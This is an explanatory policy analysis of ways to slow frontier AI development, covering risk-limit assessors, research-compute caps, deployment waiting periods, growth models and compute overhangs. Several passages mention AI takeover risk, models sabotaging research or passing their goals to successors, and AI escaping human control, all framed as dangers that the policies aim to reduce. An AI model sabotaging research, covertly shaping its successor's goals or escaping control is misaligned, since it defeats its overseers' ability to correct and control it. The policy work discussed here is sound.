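In the AI Futures Project's own modelling, the rule similarly allows faster progress than compute minimums while models are relatively weak, and slows it more once they are strong. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development might accept the rule, because it would do little to slow progress if they are right.

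The wait would also postpone the time when a model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. The public would usually get a new model before the company could use it for AI research, whereas a release gap tends to let the company use it for research first.

It is unclear when training ends, as a reader on the AI Futures Project's website pointed out. If every update restarts the nine months, a company can't correct a fault in an older model without losing the model for research. If updates don't restart them, the company can keep adding new skills to a model that counts as old. It could also recover some of the lost performance by letting an approved model think for longer on each problem.

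The same reader worried that capabilities would build up while researchers learned little about how the newest models behave in real use. Selling the models to customers would teach researchers some of this, but not how the models behave when they do AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, unless companies could exploit the exemptions too easily. Auditors would still have to read records of a new model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research or with something else, such as ordinary programming.

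### Limits set by assessed risk

Limits on compute, training and release dates all use speed as a stand-in for danger. If governments could carry it out well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a rule that limits the danger directly. The government would appoint several outside assessors and give them the same access as a company's employees. Each would estimate the chance that the company's work over a coming period would lead to an irreversible AI takeover. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1% per company per month.

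The 1% monthly limit comes from a worked example in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of AI takeover. The rule could reduce that chance to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. If three companies each run a 1% risk every month, the chance of getting through 17 months safely is 0.99 to the power of 51, or 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of takeover, as the group says. But the rule should make the takeoff longer. If it added a year, the same monthly limit would allow a total risk of about 60%. Keeping the total to 40% over those 30 months would require a limit of about 0.57%.

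This calculation also treats the companies' risks as independent. If a shared flaw made all three fail together or not at all, 17 months at 1% would add up to only 16%. The group expects risk to be lower early in the takeoff than later, so the highest monthly limit would have to be above 1% for the average to be 1%.

A risk of 1% a month is far higher than other industries accept. American aviation rules, for example, allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. Yet the AI Futures Project thinks companies might struggle to keep the risk down to even 1% when AI is changing so quickly. Its 75% figure for a full-speed takeoff implies a risk of about 2.5% per company per month.

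A monthly limit has another weakness. Gan separates the danger of using a powerful model, which builds up with time, from the danger of training a more powerful one, which builds up with each advance. A company that advances half as fast halves its monthly danger from training, but faces the same total danger from training by the time it reaches a given capability. Delay reduces that total only if safety research makes the later advances safer.

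A risk limit gives more certainty about a capability's safety than fixed compute shares do, but makes its arrival harder to predict. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so how long it would take to meet the limit is unknown. In Gan's scenario, which uses a limit close to 1% a month and takes most of its key figures from the AI Futures Project, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the limit without further safety research. Closing that gap would take at least 17 months with all of a company's compute, which would fit within the 30 months available before a rival caught up. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, it would take more than 34 months, and the government would have to give up either the risk limit or the lead.

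Gan also describes a way to meet both the risk limit and the deadline. The company would first spend all its compute on safety, then follow its original development path. Because its compute would keep growing, a company that started a year late could match its original pace of research with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and put the rest into safety. Even if safety research were only just productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 8%. Customers would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value from the first two years.

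The strongest reason to limit risk directly is that it rewards companies for any effective precaution, including ones that don't slow them down. A company might choose a design that is ten times less efficient but easier to monitor. A company that caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor would have a reason to withdraw the model until the problem was fixed, whereas a compute cap would only make the company work more slowly. A company that could show its work was safe could move ahead and use more capable models for safety research. A risk limit would also slow companies most when the danger was greatest, whereas a constant cut in compute causes most of its delay while models are still weak.

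Other high-risk industries already work on this principle. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, argues that AI companies should make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that the law should bar them from proceeding until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards. thezvi also prefers safety cases to the AI Futures Project's other options, although requiring them would be harder. IFP wants CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, to work out risk thresholds in advance, but does not yet recommend committing to a rule based on them.

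### Who would judge the risk

Estimates of a 1% monthly risk would rest on judgment, and a record without takeovers would do little to show whether they were right. Three companies would get through 17 months without a takeover 60% of the time if the true monthly risk were 1% per company, and 36% of the time if it were 2%. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as a takeover. The AI Futures Project prefers an early sign, such as a chief executive who can no longer switch off the company's own data centre, because governments may be powerless by the time any later sign appears, but it concedes that early signs are vague.

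The choice of assessors could decide the result. If four of five assessors put the risk at 0.5% and the fifth at 5%, the simple average is 1.4%, and the company has broken the limit. The AI Futures Project would give each assessor the same weight for every company, so officials could not change the weights to favour one company, but they could still choose assessors whose views they already knew.

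Few organisations could do this work today. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI companies lack features standard in older industries, such as independent auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. METR has assessed risks at several frontier companies, but its report gives no numerical estimates.

Companies would have strong reasons to press assessors for low estimates, and at present they can also withdraw assessors' access. One reader on the AI Futures Project's website pointed out that METR's employee-level access at Anthropic is voluntary, so the company could narrow it once the findings threatened to limit training. Another contrasted this with banking, where banks must by law give examiners access. Payment is another source of pressure. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes how AVERI, an AI auditing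 organisation, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models. AVERI's Miles Brundage has suggested that the industry could pay for audits through a common fund, which would make assessors less dependent on any one company.

Even accurate assessors would miss some dangers. A company can keep its own short-term risk low while neglecting research that would make much later models safe. It can also create risks for everyone else, for instance by building a model that competitors steal or copy. The AI Futures Project thinks that replacing simpler rules with a badly run version of the system could make things worse.

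A government could also misuse the system to punish a company it disliked. Setting the same compute limit for every company leaves less room for that. An official bribed to ignore forbidden training would also leave clearer evidence than an assessor who gave a suspiciously low estimate. IFP warns against any new regulatory system that could concentrate power in a few companies. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) questioned 166 experts, who generally agreed that neither governments nor AI companies should set the thresholds alone.

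## How much delay a cut in research compute buys

The delay from a cap on research compute depends on how much AI progress slows when researchers have fewer chips, and on how soon the dangerous milestones would otherwise arrive. No government has imposed such a cap, so every estimate of the delay comes from a mathematical model. These models share a simple core that can be used to calculate rough answers by hand.

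### The growth equation

Better AI software comes from research labour and research compute. Labour means the people and AI agents who think of ideas and write code, while compute runs the experiments that show which ideas work. A standard equation combines the two:

g = θ × L<sup>a</sup> × C<sup>b</sup> ÷ S<sup>β</sup>

S is software efficiency, the capability a company gets from each operation its chips perform, and g is the yearly growth rate of S. L is the amount of research labour and C is the amount of research compute. The exponents a and b measure how strongly g responds to labour and compute, respectively. If b is 0.5, quadrupling research compute doubles g. θ is a constant that converts research effort into progress. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once S has doubled.

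This is a simple case of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). In their model, a and b can add up to less than 1, because researchers who work in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

Common values for b lie between 0.4 and 0.5. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses 0.45 for compute and 0.55 for labour. The AI Futures Model, the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, assumes that ten times the compute for experiments would raise research effort about 2.5-fold, which implies a b of 0.4. That assumption is based on AI researchers' judgment, gathered through interviews and surveys, and not on measurement.

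### From a smaller share to a later date

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company cuts capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 20%, a 3.2-fold cut. Software progress slows by a factor of 3.2<sup>0.5</sup>, or about 1.8, if b is 0.5, and by a factor of 1.6 if b is 0.4. If compute and labour otherwise stayed level, an improvement that would have taken a year would take about 21 months with b at 0.5. β doesn't affect these factors, because reaching a given level of software takes the same total research effort with or without the cut.

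The company's total compute would keep growing, however. If it tripled every year, the 20% share would provide as much compute as the old 64% share after about 13 months. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute has grown about 2.2-fold a year, and at that rate the recovery would take 18 months. At Anthropic's fourfold yearly growth, it would take ten months. The OpenAI figure measures compute by the dollar value of the chips. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the real recovery would be somewhat quicker than 18 months.

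Growth at these rates may not last. Epoch AI expects each further tenfold increase in scale to add about a year to the time a company needs to build its data centres. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* adds that OpenAI and Anthropic have been expanding faster than the world's total supply. Once they hold a much larger share of that supply, they can grow only about as fast as chip production. The same cap would then cause a longer delay.

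The recovery time is also the longest delay that a single cut in the research share can cause. After the cut, research compute follows the path it would have taken anyway, but 18 months later at OpenAI's growth rate. The company's models can't fall further behind than that, because it always has at least as much compute as it would have had 18 months earlier without the cap. Nearer milestones are delayed less. If b is 0.5 and labour stays constant, a software advance one year away is delayed by about seven months, and one three years away by about 13 months. A government could cause a longer delay by lowering the share repeatedly, or by fixing the amount of research compute instead of the share.

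### What a tenfold cut would do

So far the example has counted only software. AI models also improve because companies spend more compute on training them, and a cap on research compute reduces that too. A July 2026 study used the AI Futures Model to estimate the combined effect if a company cut compute tenfold for each of experiments, AI research agents and final training runs. In the model, progress between two levels of capability took about six times as long, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the cut came two years before the Automated Coder, progress took about five times as long.

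The arithmetic behind this result is short. Let r be the size of the cut in compute and f the resulting drop in research effort, which is r<sup>b</sup> in the equation above. The slowdown N is then approximately

N = (f × r<sup>β</sup>)<sup>1/(1+β)</sup>

A company with less training compute needs better software to reach the same capability, and β determines how much harder that extra software is to find. If β is close to zero, the extra software is barely harder to find, and N is just the drop in research effort. If β is very large, N approaches the full cut in compute. With β at 1 and b at 0.5, a tenfold cut gives a 5.6-fold slowdown, close to the study's median. A 3.2-fold cut gives a 2.4-fold slowdown, compared with 1.8-fold for software alone.

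Earlier forecasting models misestimated the effect of sudden compute cuts because they multiplied current software efficiency by all the training compute a company had ever used. Applying a tenfold cut to that total in effect erased nine-tenths of the company's past training. Leaving the total unchanged understated the slowdown, because new algorithms then improved old training runs retroactively and the cut seemed to slow progress by half at most. The July study instead counts each operation at the efficiency of the software in use when the company performed it. In its model, progress first slows by the full factor of ten, then partly recovers as better software makes up for the missing chips.

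The sixfold figure compares two companies that have both stopped growing, one of them after a tenfold cut. A capped company whose total compute kept rising would slow down less in calendar time. The study also treats AI progress as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes train a new model from scratch. That takes much longer on a smaller budget, so the true slowdown might be more than sixfold.

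### Freezing growth in 2027 or in 2029

Holding compute at its current level has little effect at first, but the effect builds up. In runs of the AI Futures Model from early 2026, the delay depended heavily on when the hold began. Under the assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters, the Automated Coder arrived in 2030 and superintelligence 1.3 years later if compute kept growing. When compute for experiments and training stopped growing at the start of 2027, the Automated Coder arrived in 2039 and superintelligence more than five years after that. When growth stopped at the start of 2029, the Automated Coder was delayed by only about a year, to March 2031, and superintelligence followed about four years later.

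In these runs, growth in compute accounted for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growth in staff accounted for the rest. A freeze in 2027 removed three years of expected expansion before the Automated Coder milestone, compared with about one year for a freeze in 2029. The nine-year delay therefore depends on the Automated Coder being three years away. If it is now only a year away, a freeze at the start of 2027 would cause a delay closer to that of the 2029 freeze.

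### Estimates for current proposals

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen estimated that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI so quickly that progress keeps accelerating. They call the estimate rough, and it fits a simpler calculation. Cutting the research share from 64% to 15% is a 4.3-fold reduction, which a company would make up in 13 months if its total compute grew fourfold a year, or in 22 months if it grew 2.2-fold. They don't expect one year to be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a longer-lasting policy in place.

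Waiting periods of the lengths now under discussion, before a new model can be used for AI research, would gain less time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, projects that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The later milestone moves further because each generation of models has to wait before it can help build the next. These are medians with wide ranges, and they generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has agreed to try, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four if the company kept to it throughout.

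Lifland also modelled a six-week delay to one pretraining run while other research continued. The delay pushed back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Researchers would keep improving their methods during those six weeks, and the postponed run would benefit from the improvements.

A cap on research compute slows research at once, whereas a waiting period works mostly later in a takeoff. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer the cap but would ideally combine the two. A California bill would do both, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, think it might gain "quite optimistically, a year or so". One of their worries is that the bill exempts models trained with less than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Because algorithms are improving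 quickly, a new model below this limit could probably beat the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months. Companies could use these small new models for their research and lose little time.

### How soon the milestones might arrive

The AI Futures Project's own forecasts leave little time for any of these measures to take effect. In April, the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only a small change in August. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, all of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone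 than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all office work will arrive before 2028.

The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, staffing and compute records, and employee surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

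The evidence for that doubling is uneven. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR also reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

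Lifland and colleagues turned METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, then forecast in several ways when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent pace with no further acceleration gives a date before the end of 2027. Extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028. Among runs of the AI Futures Model that matched the 1.7-fold figure, the median was February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs also had to match slower progress in May 2026.

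That figure was unexpected. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance of so much acceleration by November. The group behind the model has not settled on an explanation. The estimates for the tenfold cut and the freezes come from versions of the model that predate that figure, so they deserve less confidence than their ranges suggest. The group has also overestimated progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their "AI 2027" scenario, a figure they later raised to 75%.

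Lifland and colleagues report that by December, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher was May 2027, and his colleagues' medians were later in 2027. If a cap starting in January delayed that milestone by a full year, it would arrive in 2028. The delay would probably be shorter, because the cap would have only a few months to slow the work before a milestone in May. The California bill's limits would start on 1 April, when much of that work might already be done.

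### Whether chips or researchers are the bottleneck

All these estimates depend on how well research labour can make up for missing compute. Researchers might learn as much from fewer experiments if they design them carefully. But some ideas work only at large scale, and finding out which ones takes a lot of chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. Substitution is fairly easy if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, the scarcer input holds research back however much of the other a company has. In the equation at the start of this section, σ equals 1. The table shows how much a cut in compute would slow research effort at each value of σ if the company's labour stayed constant and both inputs had equal weight.

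| Research share of compute | Size of cut | Easy substitution (σ = 2.58) | Middle case (σ = 1) | No substitution (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% to 20% | 3.2-fold | 1.6 times slower | 1.8 times slower | 3.2 times slower |
| 64% to 15% | 4.3-fold | 1.8 times slower | 2.1 times slower | 4.3 times slower |
| 64% to 5% | 12.8-fold | 2.3 times slower | 3.6 times slower | 12.8 times slower |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years, and the companies shifted heavily from staff to chips, which gave a σ of 2.58. Their second estimate assumed that progress depends on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best models. Those experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and σ came out at about zero, meaning that extra researchers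 would achieve almost nothing without more large experiments.

The data can't show which version is right, because they include only 27 observations, one per company per year, and no direct figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research compute always equalled a third of training compute. That assumption is a particular problem for the second version, because it makes the number of large experiments constant. Denain and Wu's figures suggest that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research as on final training runs in 2024. A wrong ratio would matter unless the true ratio had stayed the same for ten years, and there is little reason to think it did.

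The value of σ also affects how much a cap is needed. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, better software alone could cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider implausible. A cap would then slow research a great deal, but an explosion without new chips would also be less likely. If σ is above 1, such an explosion is more plausible and the same cap would slow research less.

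A more recent argument over the same question began with METR's assessment, which ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration. But experiments also use compute, and Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy more of it to test their ideas. Allowing for this, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. With his exponents, AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the rate of progress if research compute stayed fixed, but only by 2 if the company also doubled its research compute. His argument supports caps on research compute, though it relies more on Anthropic's incentives than on records of what it did.

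Automation changes the dispute because AI researchers also need chips. In Whitfill and Wu's equations, the number of AI researchers a company can run equals its inference compute times its software efficiency, divided by the compute each one needs. A cap that covers internal inference therefore reduces both labour and experiments. A rough calculation suggests that a fivefold cut would halve the speed of research by a fixed human staff but make fully automated research about 3.5 times slower. By the same calculation, the cut from 64% to 20% would make automated research about 2.5 times slower. A cap still adds most of its delay early in a takeoff, because the later steps would be much shorter even without a cap.

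A cut in research compute may cause less delay while many research tasks still need people. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that must all be done, with the share that only humans can do shrinking as AI improves. While that share is large, a shortage of people limits progress. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes good training data as another possible bottleneck.

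Trends in finished AI models provide some separate evidence that compute matters. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compares models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The length of task a model could complete rose steadily with its training compute, and at the same rate in both families. The paper predicts that if growth in OpenAI's compute slows as projected, AI will reach month-long tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than a simple extension of the trend suggests. However, the tests were small, and steady growth in compute doesn't explain why the doubling time for task length has since become shorter.

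These calculations use estimates of software progress, which are weak in general. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. Much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better data, or from a few methods that work well only at large scale. If scale matters that much, a cap would slow companies more than an exponent of 0.5 implies. If data matters more, companies could pay experts to write it without using many chips.

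### Improvements that need little compute

Companies can also make AI more useful without training a new model, by improving its scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools, instructions and memory and lets it check its own work. Much of this software is ordinary code and text files, which take far less compute to develop than a frontier model. Some people therefore argue that limits on chips would barely affect an important source of progress.

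Early results support part of this argument. Instruction files written by people have raised the success rate of AI agents by about 16 percentage points. A reliable checker can help even more. If a model succeeds half the time, making two independent attempts raises its success rate to 75%, provided the checker can pick out the correct answer. This uses at most twice the compute and requires no training.

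Better scaffolding would probably make a fixed model perhaps two to three times as productive, not ten times. If it doubled or tripled the useful work of AI researchers, and labour had an exponent of 0.5, software research would go 1.4 to 1.7 times as fast, nearly cancelling the 1.8-fold slowdown from cutting the research share to 20%. But this gain would come only once for each model, and developers would still need compute to test their scaffolding. Testing a large team of agents on long tasks uses a lot of inference, which would count towards the research cap inside a frontier company.

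## Progress that builds up unused, and when to slow down

Limiting one part of AI development doesn't stop progress in the others. While a company waits to train its next model, chipmakers keep designing faster chips and researchers keep finding better methods. This unused progress is called an overhang, and it becomes usable as soon as the limit ends. A large overhang could cancel much of the delay and make the period after a slowdown more dangerous than if there had been no slowdown.

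### Chips and algorithms

If governments stopped large training runs for a year, the chips that companies had ordered would still arrive, and each new generation would do more work per dollar. The first run after the halt could therefore be much larger than the last one before it. Chips also build up under limits on research. A company could move chips from customers back to research as soon as a cap ended, as Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. If companies had to wait before letting new models do AI research, they would build up finished models instead of chips.

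An algorithmic overhang consists of methods that researchers have found but not yet used in a full-sized model. Its size depends on how much they can learn from small experiments. Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute used to develop each one. The analysis suggests that even very strict compute limits, such as eight H100 chips or the compute used to train GPT-2, would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. But the compute needed for the more demanding innovations doubled every year, so such limits may restrict future research more than they would have in the past.

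Some methods also help much more in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> operations and four times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. During a halt, researchers could not easily tell which of their small improvements would grow with scale. They would need some time after the halt to find out, but the first large runs could bring bigger gains than expected.

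### A six-month halt and a rising cap

A simple example shows when a halt helps. Suppose larger runs and better algorithms together make training ten times as effective every year, slightly less than the recent rate. Each tenfold gain is one step. Suppose also that a danger begins three steps above today's level, and that the critical window, when preparation is most productive, is the last of those steps. Without restrictions, AI enters the window after 24 months and reaches the danger after 36.

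| Policy | What follows | Enters window (month) | Reaches danger (month) | Months in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Halt, months 0–6 | Old rate resumes | 30 | 42 | 12 |
| Halt, months 0–6 | Full catch-up at once | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Halt, months 18–24 | Catch-up over a year | 28 | 36 | 8 |
| Halt, months 30–36 | Old rate resumes | 24 | 42 | 18 |
| Halt, months 30–36 | Full catch-up at once | 24 | 36 | 12 |
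| Half-speed cap from month 18 | Cap still in force | 30 | 54 | 24 |

A six-month halt today would not lengthen the window, whether or not companies catch up afterwards. If progress resumes at the old rate, the danger comes six months later than it otherwise would. That delay is useful for work that doesn't depend on advanced models, such as passing laws or improving security. The halt is useless only if companies catch up fully or if extra time outside the window has no value.

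A halt just before the window can do harm, because AI may cross the window faster afterwards. By month 24, AI has been stuck at one and a half steps for six months. If it then catches up with the old trend within a year, it advances at one and a half times the normal speed and crosses the window in eight months instead of twelve.

Halting inside the window works well if progress then resumes at the old rate, but if progress catches up fully, the halt gains only the months it lasts beyond month 36. A halt from month 35 to month 41 would gain five months, but AI would then jump from just below the dangerous level to well past it, and the government would have to know almost exactly where that level was in advance.

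The half-speed cap does best partly because it lasts much longer. A twelve-month halt inside the window, followed by the old rate, would also give 24 months. The cap's advantage is that a government can misjudge the window by a year and still slow AI down inside it. But the cap leaves a larger overhang. By month 54, unrestricted development would have been one and a half steps ahead, a gap of about thirtyfold, compared with threefold after a six-month halt. Lifting the cap suddenly then would be very risky.

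A growing overhang also makes the cap harder to enforce. felipecalerof notes that reaching the forbidden level gets cheaper every year, so more countries and smaller groups can do it, and anyone who exceeds the cap gains more. A slowly rising cap eases this problem somewhat, but a complete halt does not. A rising cap might also last until progress slows for other reasons, such as physical limits on the size of training runs, and the overhang would then shrink without a sudden jump in capabilities.

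### Time in the critical window

The best time to slow down depends on the danger. For job losses, it may begin when the first workers lose their jobs, because voters are then most likely to support measures such as better unemployment pay. For AI that escapes human control, it comes shortly before models are able to escape, when researchers can deliberately build realistic examples of the faults they fear.

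Preparation probably becomes more productive gradually, and nobody will know exactly when a window opens. This is why felipecalerof wants limits that a government can tighten or loosen. Researchers may also learn all they can from models at one level and need slightly better ones to learn more. Staying in the window is also risky, because it gives thieves more time to steal a powerful model and other developers more time to build one. If nobody used the time to prepare, the delay could do more harm than good.

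felipecalerof would accept a full pause if harm came suddenly, if nothing gave warning of it, or if preparation took too long for a slowdown. A pause could also be better if preparation close to the danger is not much more productive than earlier preparation, because there would then be little reason to save time for the window. MIRI's case for a moratorium relies on the lack of warning and the length of preparation. A series of new dangers, or a window that never closes, could also justify a permanent speed limit.

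The AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040 and make good use of the time. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's authors, argues that five well-used years could reduce risk more than ten years at a low level of capability. For example, safety research done before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would mostly have been wasted. The author puts the chance of a great future at 95% after ten years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude compute caps and 20% with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, but they count against waiting for an ideal policy, because even crude caps more than double the chance of a great future.

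### How far progress catches up

The example assumes catch-up, but AI Impacts considers both extremes, full catch-up and a simple return to the old rate of progress, unrealistic. Progress would be rapid after a slowdown only if companies could regain lost ground and the limit ended suddenly. A limit might end suddenly if it had an expiry date, a court struck it down, or a foreign breakthrough frightened the government into repealing it.

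Companies coming out of a halt would lack experience. A training run of 10<sup>28</sup> operations would go better for a company that had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> the year before. Companies would also have missed the feedback that normally speeds up progress, in which new models bring in revenue and investment, attract researchers, produce data and help with research. Epoch AI expects investors to fund expansion in stages, checking the returns from each product before paying for more, so a company might struggle to raise money for a run many times larger than its last.

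A rule reserving a minimum share of compute for customers would preserve more of this feedback than a halt would, so a fast recovery would be more likely if the rule ended.

There is little historical evidence for catch-up. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* reports a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event interrupted progress, which then returned to its old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress in 1939, but engineers went on to develop jet engines for aircraft. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very quickly for two years without quite reaching the earlier trend. Progress in optical cables stopped and then fully caught up, but it had stopped because of a technical problem whose solution needed three changes at once.

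AI Impacts suggests several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments often extend temporary rules or replace them with permanent ones. Scientists paused experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, then replaced the pause with strict guidelines, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and discourages students from entering a field. And if AI companies buy fewer chips, chipmakers have less money and less reason to improve them.

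This evidence is only weakly reassuring, because few countries have fully lifted a ban on a technology while its main input kept improving. One reader of AI Impacts replied that AI may differ from most technologies because its bottleneck could be compute, which gets cheaper whether or not frontier development stops. The argument about chip demand is weaker for the proposals that move compute to customers, since companies would still buy chips. felipecalerof expects a five-year cap on research to slow chip progress somewhat, but says chips are now so scarce that demand might not drop below supply.

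### Delaying training without slowing research

A recent proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows how a limit on training could cause unused algorithms to build up. He suggested that developers agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. They would not train models to a perplexity below the limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

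Larsen and colleagues support the idea but warn that companies would still have every reason to improve their algorithms. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a company that delayed training for a year would have an unused threefold improvement. If it then broke the agreement, it could quickly return nearly to the old trend. A rival outside the agreement could steal the improvement without running the experiments behind it. Lifland made the same argument in November 2026, naming China as a possible thief, and concluded that pacing works much better if it slows research as well as training.

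The perplexity limit has other gaps. A company could continue post-training, the later stages that teach a model to solve problems, and Larsen and colleagues think today's pre-trained models may already be good enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher this way. The company could also make a model look less capable than it is. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity but could still be very capable. Auditors would easily catch that trick but might miss subtler ones.

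Even so, Larsen and colleagues would accept the limit as a first step. An overhang does more harm than good only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained earlier, and a government may avoid a sudden jump by lifting the limit gradually. They would prefer to restrict research into pre-training algorithms too.

### The stock of chips in a long slowdown

A slowdown lasting many years would build up far more chips. Plan A would hold back software from about 2030 but allow computing power to keep growing. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as without the extra chips,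 so one that would have lasted a year would last two weeks. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and last less than a day.

These figures depend heavily on the estimate behind them. With the exponent of 0.5 that some models use for research compute, ten thousand times the compute would make research a hundred times as fast, and the year would shrink to almost four days. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* on the forum LessWrong objected that research also needs time that extra chips can't replace. If an experiment takes a week to give a result, the next one has to wait. This makes a one-day explosion hard to believe, but an explosion lasting a few weeks would still leave governments almost no time to react.

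Unused algorithms would build up as well. Under Plan A, companies would publish their research, and an international body would decide which methods were too dangerous to use. A country that broke the deal could adopt all the forbidden methods at once. Many more countries and companies would also own enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each might be tempted to move first because it feared the others.

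How much this matters depends on the risk of an AI takeover without a deal. Forethought considers it a minor drawback if a takeover is almost certain without one. But if the risk is only about 10%, because a shortage of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion, a large stock of chips could create the danger the deal was meant to avoid.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* concedes that the extra chips could leave the world worse off than no slowdown. It still favors building them, because researchers need better AI to help with safety, and inspectors can guard chips more easily than algorithms. Extra compute also lets companies use less efficient but safer designs, such as models that reason in readable text instead of in internal numbers that people can't follow.

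Forethought leans towards the opposite policy of freezing the supply of chips and letting software improve slowly. A government could later add chips if this proved unsafe, but it would find it very hard to give up vast data centres it had already built. However, new algorithms leak to secret projects, and the most efficient ones may produce models that are harder to understand.

### Destroying the chips if a deal fails

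Plan A would deal with the stock of chips through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada. Each country's chips would stop working unless the other kept sending encrypted permission. If one side broke the deal, the other would withhold permission and destroy the data centres. Both would keep a protected reserve of chips in roughly the proportions they held before the deal. The ability to reverse progress is one of the plan's four principles, according to an interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

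Forethought doubts that this would work quickly enough. If inspectors took several days to notice a violation, an intelligence explosion might already be over, or the violator might have copied its models and algorithms elsewhere. The violator could also have secretly disabled the shutdown system or sent troops to defend its data centres. If a third power such as Europe had data centres near China, the United States would have to trust China to destroy them.

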